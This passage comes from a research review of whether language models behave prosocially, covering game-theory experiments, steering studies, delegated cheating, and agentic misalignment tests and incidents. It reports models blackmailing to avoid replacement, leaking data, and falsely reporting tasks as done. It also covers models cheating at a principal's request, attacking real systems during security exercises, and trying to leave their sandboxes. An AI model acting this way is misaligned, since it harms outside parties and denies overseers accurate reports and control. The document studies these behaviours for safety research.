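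Lekeas and Stamatopoulos applied the lens to prompts in which both players had been defecting for 5 to 24 rounds, and compared only the probabilities of "Cooperate" and "Defect". In Llama-3-8B, "Defect" is more likely through the first 24 of 32 layers. The probability of "Cooperate" then rises to 95% near the end, but falls to 39% at the final layer. In both Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, it peaks at 97%, then falls to 82% in Llama and 59% in Qwen. The late rise disappears in the 8B model when the actions are called "Circle" and "Square" instead.

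The paper argues that the size of the last correction matches how much each model cooperates when it reasons step by step. This seems to rest on a misreading of the paper's own scale, which measures distance from equilibrium. The paper treats Llama-3-70B's distance of 0.00 as full cooperation, but it means that both players always defected. So the model with the most cooperative final readout defected the most. The readouts fit the one-word answers better, where the 8B model defects and the two larger ones cooperate.

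The most direct evidence on post-training comes from the base version of Llama-3-8B, whose readout favours cooperation much earlier, reaches about 99% and stays there. Post-training apparently didn't create the surge in this model, and may have added the correction that limits it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest that the tendency comes from human writing, which they describe as mostly cooperative in tone.

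Only one base model was tested, with an older set of prompts. With those prompts, the post-trained model's surge peaked at about 80%, not 95%, so some of the difference in height may come from the prompts. The prompt also lists "Cooperate" before "Defect", and the comparison covers only the named game. For the post-trained model, the disguised game shows that order alone doesn't produce the late surge. The base model didn't get the same check, so its 99% could reflect a habit of choosing the first option, as could SmolLM2's generosity. The base model of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, which is the starting point for the Tülu family, contributed about 98% of the time at every payoff in CoopShift.

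They also changed the network's activity to see whether they could control the choice. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list of numbers. By setting the strength of one direction at one layer of Llama-3-8B, they moved the probability of "Cooperate" from 0% to about 93%, and the text stayed fluent. This is strong evidence that the direction affects the decision.

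Pushing the model in the "cooperative" direction does not consistently make it kinder, though. In the stag hunt, two players earn the most if both hunt a stag, but hunting a hare is safer because it needs no partner. The push made the model choose the hare more often. When the researchers extracted the direction again from new prompts, they got a different one, which had almost no effect when they set its strength in the same way.

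### Generosity in the dictator game

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for the source of generosity in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without using the words "cooperate" and "defect". They asked the model to divide $100 with a stranger and calculated its average gift from the probabilities of its possible answers. With a neutral prompt it gave away 46.4%, close to the 49.1% it gave when the prompt called it "generous" and well above the 22.1% it gave when the prompt called it "selfish".

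To find what differed inside the network, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many separate features. Each feature tends to respond to something recognisable, such as equal division or very small amounts. They selected 2,048 features whose activity differed consistently between generous and selfish prompts, across nine prompt pairs with varied wording and sums. They then sorted some of these features by whether each was more active on quick judgements, such as recognising a sentence's sentiment, or on problems that need several reasoning steps.

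The researchers then swapped the features' values between prompts. The prompt still described the model as generous, but the selected features took their values from the selfish prompt. Swapping the features linked to multi-step problems lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point difference between the two prompts. Swapping the quick-judgement features lowered it by 1.0 point, and swapping an equally large random set of the unsorted features lowered it by 0.6 points.

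For prompts that didn't describe the model's character, Zhang and colleagues combined the differences into one adjustment per layer:

new activity = old activity + α × (generous − selfish difference)

A positive α makes the model more generous, and a negative α makes it more selfish. The adjustment came from the dictator game, but it also worked in other games. In a trust game, where an investor sends money to someone who may return some of it, the model normally invested 16.4% of its money. That rose to 43.2% with α = 1 and fell to 2.8% with α = −1. The same adjustment barely changed answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it wasn't just making the model give larger numbers.

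These internal features carry over between games better than the direction that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found, which counts against the idea that all generous behaviour in models is a reaction to a particular word. But a model that gives nearly half its money to a stranger and invests only a sixth of it in a trust game is not equally generous in every situation.

The experiment also can't show where the features came from, because it tested only a post-trained model. The base version of that model is public, so researchers could apply the same adjustment to it. If the adjustment works equally well there, the features behind generosity probably come from pretraining, even if post-training changed how often the model uses them.

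### Which explanations gain and lose

The evidence counts most against the idea that assistant training makes models generally kind. In most of CoopShift's games, post-trained models cooperate less than their base models, and their choices depend heavily on how much history they can see. The three large models in the word-swapping experiment are kind to a partner when one of the options is called "Cooperate" and much less kind when the options are shapes.

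There is slight support for the idea that models absorb a favourable attitude to cooperation from text. The surge in Llama-3's base model fits this idea, as does the strong effect of the word "cooperate", which writers mostly use approvingly. However, a model could react to a word with good associations without having an idealised picture of how people behave. Post-training can also affect a model's forecasts and its behaviour differently. It made models worse at predicting people's choices in long games, but made CoopShift's models react more strongly to the history of their own games.

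The evidence gives more support to the capability explanation. Several base models don't respond to the payoffs at all, and even large post-trained models play erratically when the familiar words are removed. SocialEval's candidate lines don't have labels like "Cooperate", but some models may still choose a line because it sounds friendly, without working out its effect. Researchers could test this by writing the same move in warm and in cold language. For example, a model playing Mara could choose between "You'd be wonderful, but I'd hate to see you lose your evenings" and "Don't apply, the hours are awful". Both lines discourage Tom, so choosing the first would show a preference for warm wording.

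These games do little to weaken the safety-training view where it is strongest, because none of them asks a model to deceive anyone or play a villain. Keeping a token is selfish, but developers don't train models to refuse to do it.

### The missing experiment

Neither SocialEval nor Yi and colleagues compared models with their base versions. Running SocialEval or Moral RolePlay on matched base and post-trained models would help settle whether post-training creates the prosocial lean. Many of the open models in SocialEval have public base versions, and CoopShift's seven model families also include intermediate stages.

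If safety training causes the drop in scores from prosocial to antisocial scripts, the drop should be smaller for a base model than for its post-trained version, especially in induction. If bad planning or the training text causes it, the drop should be similar for both models.

Base models follow instructions poorly, so they could score low in every setting. A small gap between two scores near chance would be uninformative. Researchers could reduce this problem by showing the base model a few completed stories before each test and by presenting the script as a document to continue.

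CoopShift's payoff test suggests another safeguard. Researchers could give the model the same lines to choose from for Mara and change only her goal, from encouraging Tom to apply to talking him out of it. A model that chose the same lines both times would not be pursuing either goal, however kind or cruel the lines sounded. Only models that changed their choices would provide useful evidence about a prosocial lean.

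The ideal comparison would add a version trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. Ordinary post-training does both, so a base model and a chatbot differ in skill as well as in safety training. If the instruction-following version manipulated Tom successfully and the fully trained one did not, safety training would be the likely cause of the difference. If both failed, they would probably lack the skill.

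To test how well a base model writes villains, researchers could give it a character profile and a scene to continue, then have judges rate the result without knowing which model wrote it. The characters would have to be new, because a base model may have read the novels that Yi and colleagues used and could portray Joffrey Baratheon well from memory.

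## Whether the prosocial lean holds when a goal or an instruction pulls the other way

Scripts and small games show how a model behaves when little depends on its choices. An AI agent is a model that uses software to carry out tasks for someone, its *principal*, who may gain from unkind or dishonest conduct. Suppose Mara has an agent prepare her application for the promotion and asks it to inflate her sales figures. A prosocial lean is a reason to trust the agent only if the lean persists when the agent gets such a request. Gemini 3 Pro gives some reason to doubt that it will, since it stopped cooperating in Affonso's games as soon as defection became safe.

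### Cheating on request

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) compared people and models directly in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In their die-roll task, participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60. Each of 390 principals wrote instructions telling a human agent and a machine agent how to report the rolls for them. The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4.

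The human agents had a financial reason to obey, because they could earn 5 cents for each report that matched the principal's wishes. If the principal wanted ten sixes, an honest agent would report only the two real sixes and could earn 10 cents instead of 50.

In a second task, principals earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income. A tax of 35% on the declared amount went to the Red Cross, and full cheating meant declaring nothing. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research, gives the share of requests for full cheating that each kind of agent carried out:

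| Task | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

GPT-4 refused much less often than people did when a principal wrote something like "please cheat for the maximum". Both GPT-4 and people carried out more than 96% of the requests for honesty, so GPT-4 wasn't cheating on its own initiative. In a further run of the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%.

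Cheating in the tax task takes money from a charity, and GPT-4 complied with instructions to cheat about a third less often there than in the die-roll task. People's compliance fell by slightly more. The loss to the charity, or the familiar idea that tax evasion is wrong, may have influenced GPT-4, but it still complied far more often than people did.

Köbis and colleagues also added warnings. Reminding GPT-4 that inaccurate reporting is dishonest usually stopped it from cheating at dice, but the three newer models usually kept cheating. The only warning that usually stopped them was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the principal's message. This looks more like obedience to the latest instruction than concern about honesty.

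The models date from 2023 and 2024, and each decision was worth only a few cents. The results still count against the view that models are generally more prosocial than people. GPT-4, though not necessarily the same version, offered exactly half every time in Mei and colleagues' dictator games, but that evidently didn't mean it would refuse to cheat for someone else.

### A goal in place of an instruction

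People who delegate a task don't always have to ask for a lie to get one. In an earlier part of Köbis and colleagues' research, 95% of people reported die rolls honestly when they did so themselves. When they could instead set a dial for a machine anywhere from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. This suggests that many people will accept cheating if they don't have to ask for it explicitly. The machine was a simple program, so the result is about people, not language models. A language model given a profit goal has to infer how much dishonesty, if any, is acceptable.

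Some evidence suggests that models go too far in pursuing a goal. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that models deceived strategically when they bargained with incomplete information, and it identifies training agents for financial gain as a risk. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Anthropic mentions this case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) but doesn't say how often it happened.

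Models can also deceive the people they work for. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools. The models typically guessed the results, substituted other sources or made up files. Instructions meant to prevent this helped only a little.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes similar behaviour in a working laboratory. Over two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with agents that could send email and remember earlier events. In several cases, the agents reported completing tasks that they hadn't.

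This kind of deceit doesn't require ill will, since an employee might do the same to please a manager. It may be related to the models' preference for positive lines in SocialEval, because "the work is done" is a more pleasant message than "the tool is broken", but this is a guess that these studies don't test.

### Conflicts with an employer

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which a model's goal conflicted with the wishes of the fictional company that deployed it. According to an abstract from MATS, an AI safety research programme, the models had harmless business goals, could send emails without approval and had access to sensitive information. They then faced either replacement by a newer model or a change in the company's direction that conflicted with their goal.

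Models from every developer tested acted against the company in at least some cases, for example by blackmailing officials or leaking information to competitors, often despite direct orders not to. The highest blackmail rate for Claude Opus 4 was 96%, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's summary of its later work on the problem.

That figure comes from an extreme scenario. The harmful act was the model's only way to avoid replacement or reach its goal, and Anthropic thought it unlikely that any of the exact situations would occur in real life. Models may also recognise such a neat dilemma as a test. When the researchers asked Claude to judge whether the situation was real before acting, it misbehaved more often when it said the situation was real. Recognising the test therefore seems to have improved Claude's behaviour, so the results aren't necessarily less worrying just because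 models can recognise these tests.

The newest follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), describes other failures, in which models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels and coached whistleblowers. Cyber Magazine (2026) reports that the models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The researchers set up simulated workplaces and searched for interesting failures, so their cases are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does in ordinary use.

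Some of these failures look prosocial. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to label transcripts according to whether another model had obeyed its operator. Cyber Magazine reports that Claude sometimes gave false labels, apparently to protect fictional AI systems by delaying experiments that would harm them. Concern for others can therefore conflict with honesty towards a principal. A test that counts every breach of instructions as antisocial would misclassify this behaviour.

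### Recklessness in the 2026 security exercises

Most of these tests were simulations, but in four incidents that Anthropic examined in its September 2026 assessment, Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations. The models were doing security exercises that required them to find a hidden piece of information. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

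Anthropic's first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated them as closer to operational failures because the models had repeatedly called their surroundings simulated. The company later concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

The evidence for biased interpretation is strong in Mythos 5's case. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model each piece of output from the incident separately, the copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified only about 1% as signs of the real internet.

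Anthropic also replayed the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. When stronger signs that the target was real were added, Mythos 5 said it might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but still went ahead in about 45%, the same as before. The model always abandoned that route only when a line stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

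Reminders about which systems were part of the exercise worked only briefly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps since then. The models in Köbis and colleagues' study also responded best to a ban at the very end of the message, so in both cases the rule seems to have influenced the model mainly when the model had just read it.

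Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that it had reached a real company, but assumed without checking that the company had agreed to take part. In replays, it took some action against the company's system about 69% of the time. That fell to 23% when a notice said that access wasn't permitted, and to zero when the user's message prohibited it.

None of this behavior looks intended to hurt anyone. The models kept working on the assigned exercise and didn't try to hide what they had done. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times after accidentally making its task impossible, but the stop command didn't work.

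When asked about the harm in the usual way, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm 13% of the time, compared with 27% when promised that operators wouldn't see the answer. Its answers therefore depended partly on who it was told would read them, though Anthropic found no clear evidence that it was knowingly misleading anyone.

### Which models were reckless in which tests

Anthropic then built two simulations to compare its models. In one, the only solution to a security exercise lay outside the permitted area. In the other, models were given ordinary programming work they couldn't finish without testing or breaking the limits of their isolated workspace.

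| Model | Severely harmful act in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst model in both tests, but in Anthropic's own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the workspace more often. Mythos 5.1's results differ most between the tests. It never tried to leave the workspace, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the security exercises. As in the economic games, a model's behaviour in one situation is a poor guide to its behaviour in another, even when both seem to test the same thing.

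The rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because another model ran the simulations and tried to provoke bad behaviour. In every run with a severely harmful act, the model had also correctly said that something about the situation was fake. If models behave worse when they believe that nothing is real, simulations can exaggerate the danger. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, though, Claude behaved better when it said it was being tested. Recognising a test can evidently make a model behave better or worse, so researchers can't correct for it by assuming that the true rate is higher or lower.

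Believing that a scenario is simulated wouldn't fully excuse the behaviour either. Mythos 5 believed, or at least said, that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems. An agent that behaves well only when it thinks a situation is real can do real harm when it mistakes that situation for a simulation.

### Training that carries over and training that doesn't

Developers can train models to behave better in such tests. The harder problem is getting the improvement to carry over to situations that the training didn't cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this with three workplace tests that gave a model the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples, with these results:

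| Additional training | Amount of text, tokens | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with good ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises people who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

(A token is a word or a piece of a word.)

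Examples that only showed correct behaviour made little difference, even though they closely resembled the tests. Examples that also explained the reasons for it worked much better. The advice examples were the most efficient, although the AI in them only talks to a user and never faces an incentive to misbehave itself. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, since misconduct was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's statement of its values.

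The model trained on advice also did better than the others on a separate, broader set of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, was trained on dilemmas like those in the workplace tests. It almost stopped blackmailing, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A model can therefore do well on tests that resemble its training and still misbehave in other situations.

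Kutasov and colleagues think the original misconduct came from a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. In a dramatic situation at work, the model may have fallen back on its pretraining text, which includes many stories about dangerous AIs. In one experiment that supports this explanation, training on documents about Anthropic's values and on stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. If the explanation is correct, fiction may give models a flattering picture of people and an unflattering one of AI systems.

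In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on playing the character of Claude. This counts somewhat against the view that safety training explains the low antisocial scores in SocialEval, because a model playing Mara also has another name, so the training should have had less influence on it there.

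Earlier training can also change what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before training them on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on the same examples could still end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first. So the examples alone don't show researchers how a prosocial lean will generalise.

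The improvements have limits. *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in these tests. Every Claude model released since Opus 4.5 has been trained with Kutasov and colleagues' methods, yet later models were reckless in the security exercises. A model can refuse to blackmail an engineer without being able to notice that a computer system belongs to a stranger or accept that a task is impossible.

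Anthropic had prepared training tasks that rewarded a model for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without. Employees found the version without them more usable, and its safety scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released that one. It now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more of this training averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The experiment used only 12 scenarios, but it suggests that training can reduce this kind of recklessness if it covers the right situations.

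### Contagion between agents

Agents increasingly work with other agents, whose behaviour may affect their own. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had groups of three copies of a model play five-round social dilemmas, with a short conversation before each decision. In some groups, all three players had neutral instructions to be a competitive player. In others, one player had these instructions, one also valued other people's well-being, and one had instructions to win by any means, including lying.

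Before and after each game, the neutral player answered yes-or-no questions about its character. The table shows how far its scores for agreeableness and Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate people) changed, in percentage points:

| Model | Agreeableness, neutral group | Agreeableness, mixed group | Machiavellianism, neutral group | Machiavellianism, mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17 | −32 | +6 | +36 |
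| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −9 | −15 | +14 | +25 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +4 | +3 | −9 | −8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Llama and DeepSeek described themselves as less prosocial after playing, and the drop was larger when their partner was malicious. Qwen and gpt-oss mostly didn't, so this contagion doesn't happen in all models. The scores come from a questionnaire, and Chang and colleagues don't report whether the neutral players began to defect more. After reading several rounds of lies and betrayal, a model may answer the questionnaire as a character who fits that story, without becoming more likely to cheat in its next task.

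Repeating the original instructions before every turn made the models more Machiavellian. Llama's Machiavellianism score rose by 45 points, and Qwen's rose by 7, whereas it had fallen without the repetition. Chang and colleagues suggest that the instructions leave out much of a model's usual character. A simpler possibility is that the instructions told the model to be competitive and each repetition reinforced this.

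Chang and colleagues had more success when they also reminded models of their earlier traits, with statements such as "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect". Llama's Machiavellianism score then rose by only 4 points. But the statements came from the questionnaires the researchers used to measure the traits, so part of the improvement may come from giving the model the answers.

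Groups of agents can cause problems even if no agent changes another's character. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarises a 2026 experiment in which teams of agents found more effective solutions than single agents but behaved worse. In a real incident that year, OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how the agents worked together over several days. Tests of one model at a time would miss this kind of behaviour.

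### How a poor manipulator can be an obedient cheat

A model can be bad at playing a manipulator and still readily cheat for a principal. GPT-4o's SocialEval score fell by more than half when the goal was antisocial, but it carried out 98% of the requests to cheat at dice.

Any model can report ten sixes in the die-roll task, but talking Tom out of applying for a job takes sustained deception. Because GPT-4o obeyed in the die-roll task, its low antisocial score is less likely to be due to a general refusal to do wrong, and more likely to be due partly to poor social skill.

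Reluctance could still matter if it depends on how visible the victim is. The die-roll task has no obvious victim, while Tom is a named person who replies. The tax task falls between them, and GPT-4's compliance there was lower. Safety training may also make models better at detecting cruelty in a conversation than harm done through a form or a line of code. In the security exercises, the victims were strangers whom the models never spoke to and could dismiss as part of a simulation.

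The security exercises also count against the idea that reluctance explains the SocialEval results. Mythos 5 often treated harm as acceptable because it believed the setting was simulated. SocialEval is openly fictional, so a model that reasoned this way would not object to manipulating Tom. But the models in SocialEval were much older, and Mythos 5 had trained on many simulated computer tasks, so the older models may reason differently about fiction.

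Reluctance can also look like inability. According to an Anthropic summary, Claude models sometimes respond that they can't do a harmful version of a task they can otherwise perform. A model's own explanation of a failure is therefore weak evidence of its cause.

A better test would keep the harm the same and change how the model has to cause it. Suppose Mara wants Tom to miss an application deadline. In one version, she asks her agent to enter a later date in his calendar. In another, she asks it to convince him in conversation that the deadline has moved. If the agent changed the calendar but failed to mislead Tom in conversation, researchers could use the surprise-party test described earlier to find out whether it was unable or unwilling to deceive him.

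## What the differences mean for trusting models in social roles

Trusting a model here means relying on it for a specific task. Mara could ask one model to play Tom while she practises a difficult conversation, to negotiate her salary, and to tell her whether she has treated Tom fairly. If the model leaned prosocial, the practice would be less realistic and the negotiation could cost her money. Whether the advice improved would depend on whether the model was being kind to her or to Tom.

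### Standing in for people

A simulated group can match a real one on average even if its members don't behave like real people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network, but with a copy of a model in place of each person. The study tested nine open models, which cooperated at very different rates, and did most of its analysis with Llama 4, whose average came closest to people's. The prompts called the two options green and brown to make the model less likely to recognise the game.

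The table gives the average cooperation rate and the spread, which is the standard deviation of the individual players' rates in percentage points:

| Network | People, average | Llama 4, average | People, spread | Llama 4, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed neighbours each | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| 2 to 16 fixed neighbours | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Four neighbours, changing every round | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 | 4.7 |
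| 2 to 16 neighbours, changing every round | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 | 8.9 |

In three of the four networks, Llama 4's players were much more alike than people. When each player had four changing neighbours, most of Llama 4's players probably had cooperation rates within ten points of the average, while people's rates varied far more. Giving the players different personas made no real difference.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that the model matches people's behaviour as a group but not as individuals. The second row doesn't fit this, because the spread there is nearly right and the average is 9 points too low. They also report that hypothetical players who all chose at random with the same fixed probability matched people in that network better than Llama 4 did. But their distance measure also penalises a wrong average, and these players were given the right one. The gap between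 Llama 4's average and people's is large enough to account for its entire distance from them (0.091).

The evidence about how players reacted to their neighbours is more convincing. Llama 4's players usually responded more sharply than people to how many neighbours had cooperated. In the first network, after defecting, they responded in the opposite direction to people. Replacing a fifth of the players with random ones brought some results closer to the human data, but the reactions still didn't match.

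Two earlier studies are more favourable to simulation. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) had copies of GPT-4o mini play the public goods game and compared their play with published human results. People give more when the experimenter calls it the "Teamwork Game" than when it is the "Taxation Game", and so did the model. People also give about 6% more when everyone can see the contributions, while the model's contributions rose from about 35% of its money to about 60%. Sreedhar and colleagues reasonably conclude that such simulations can predict the direction of an effect but often exaggerate its size.

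One result from Sreedhar and colleagues is less encouraging than they suggest. Over five rounds, giving fell from 75% to 55% among players who had heard the friendly name and rose from 30% to 45% among those who had heard the unfriendly one. They take this as a sign that the effect of the name wears off, as it does in people. But the overall average barely changed, from about 53% to 50%, whereas in human groups, as they mention, contributions shrink from round to round until almost nothing is left.

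In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 104 simulated characters and 54 people how willing they would be to help, donate, volunteer, cooperate, share information and recycle. GPT-4o's average willingness was fairly close to people's, GPT-3.5's was higher and Llama 3's was much lower. The questions were about intentions, so people may also have overstated their willingness. Financial incentives worked well on people but had mixed effects on the models. Even GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which responded to incentives in all six situations, responded less than people did.

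Together, these two studies show how a forecast could get the direction of every effect right and still lead to the wrong policy. Suppose a council wants residents to contribute to a shared garden and is choosing between publishing contributors' names and paying them a small rebate. If a model responds more strongly to publicity than people do, and less strongly to money, publishing names could produce better results in the simulation even though the rebate would work better with real residents.

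### A forecast without the free rider

A forecast can still be wrong if the simulation gets the average right but leaves out selfish people. Suppose four neighbours can each put up to $20 a month into a garden fund. Three of them each give $20 in the first month, and after that each gives the average of what the other three neighbours gave the month before. The fourth never gives anything. The fund receives $60 in the first month, an average of $15 per neighbour.

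A simulation could match this average with four similar players who each give $15 at first and then follow the same matching rule:

| Month | Real group | Simulated group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60.00 | $60 |
| 2 | $40.00 | $60 |
| 3 | $26.67 | $60 |
| 4 | $17.78 | $60 |
| 5 | $11.85 | $60 |

In the second month, each of the three contributors sees that the others gave $20, $20 and nothing, and gives the average, $13.33. Their gifts shrink by a third every month. Nobody in the simulated group has a reason to give less, so by the fifth month the forecast is five times too high.

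The forecast would also underestimate the benefit of enforcement. If a fine made the fourth neighbour pay $20 from the start, the real fund would receive $80 every month, $68 more than it would otherwise get in month five. The simulated group has no free rider, so the council might decide a fine wasn't worth the trouble.

Real people don't follow such a simple rule, but the example shows why Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues consider a matching average useful only for limited forecasts under conditions close to the original experiment. A council that wants to predict how people will respond to a new rule also needs the model to match the mix of people and how they react.

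Models can produce some bad behaviour if researchers set up the conditions for it. In a classroom simulation by Sreedhar and colleagues, student characters could cheat when deadlines were strict and assignments were hard, but only after the researchers gave them a private place to talk. The researchers therefore had to think of cheating before the simulation could show it, which seriously limits the use of such simulations for discovering how people will get round a new policy.

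### Practising with a model

When someone rehearses with a model, it plays one difficult person, so its average behaviour matters less than whether it is difficult in the way that person would be. Someone who practises Ming Qin's scene with a bully who backs down when challenged could learn a response that gets them hurt. When Claude played Queen Maeve, it shouted where a real manipulator would charm. Practising with a model that does this prepares people for open hostility but not for manipulation.

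Practice negotiations have a similar problem. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites earlier findings that models concede to persistence where a person would hold out. Someone who rehearses salary talks with such a model may learn that asking a fourth time works, and then annoy their boss by trying it.

A fairly soft opponent may still suit a beginner, and Mara can usefully practise stating her case calmly even if the model gives in too soon. But an employer shouldn't treat success against a model as evidence that someone can handle a real bully. To find out, the employer would have to test people who practised with the model and people who practised with an actor against someone neither group had met.

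### Acting for someone

When a model negotiates or buys on someone's behalf, its generosity costs that person money. Suppose Mara's agent plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with another company's agent, at the payoffs given earlier (8 points each for mutual cooperation, 4 each for mutual defection, and 12 and 0 when only one defects). These are the totals, with Mara's agent first:

| Mara's agent | Other agent always defects | Other agent plays tit-for-tat |
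|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0, 120 | 80, 80 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 36, 48 | 80, 80 |
| Always defects | 40, 40 | 48, 36 |

The always-cooperating agent earns nothing against the defector. Tit-for-tat loses only the first round and then defects too, and it does as well as the always-cooperating agent with a partner who reciprocates.

If Mara's agent meets a mix of these two kinds of partner, always cooperating still earns more than always defecting as long as fewer than about 44% of them are defectors. But a defector earns 120 points from an agent that always cooperates and only 48 from a tit-for-tat player, so an agent known for always cooperating will attract people who want to exploit it.

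The models in Affonso's games rarely let themselves be exploited, and even the most cooperative one nearly always defected after a betrayal. But a betrayal in those games was a plainly labelled move, whereas in a conversation an agent first has to notice that someone is taking advantage of it.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which two players divide ten coins. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages and then propose a split. Over many rounds, both do best if they tell the truth and always give the coins to whoever values them more.

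A small model trained to earn as much as it could against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason only briefly, learned to exploit it. For instance, when the small model held scissors and the larger one held rock, it would say that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model accepted this. That looks more like gullibility than generosity, but anyone the larger model was acting for would lose money either way.

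When Piche and colleagues used ordinary reward training to teach models from several families to maximise their own rewards, all the models became greedy, including some that had started out fairly cooperative. A company that trains its purchasing agent purely for profit may therefore remove any tendency the agent had to cooperate.

### Training agents to cooperate without being exploited

Piche and colleagues had more success with a method called Advantage Alignment. In reward training, an action's "advantage" is how much better it turned out for a player than expected, and training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment adds a term for the partner. Leaving out the discounting of older rounds, an action's weight is

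weight = own advantage + β × (sum of own past advantages) × (partner's advantage)

where β sets how much the partner matters. Suppose β is 1 and giving up some coins has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for its partner. If the agent's past advantages add up to +2, the weight is −1 + 2 × 3 = 5, and training reinforces the generous move. If they add up to −2, the weight is −1 − 6 = −7, and training discourages it. The agent learns to be generous when things have gone well with a partner and to hold back when they haven't.

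These are the average points per round in the coin game:

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents trained for the joint total | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Two greedy agents | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Joint-total agent and greedy agent | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and joint-total agent | 44.9 | 37.1 |

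The new agents lose little to greedy agents and cooperate fairly well with each other. A new opponent trained to beat them learned to cooperate instead. But they also take some advantage of partners who are always generous, as the last row shows. Whoever an agent represents may not mind this, but it could hurt a partner such as an elderly customer with a trusting agent.

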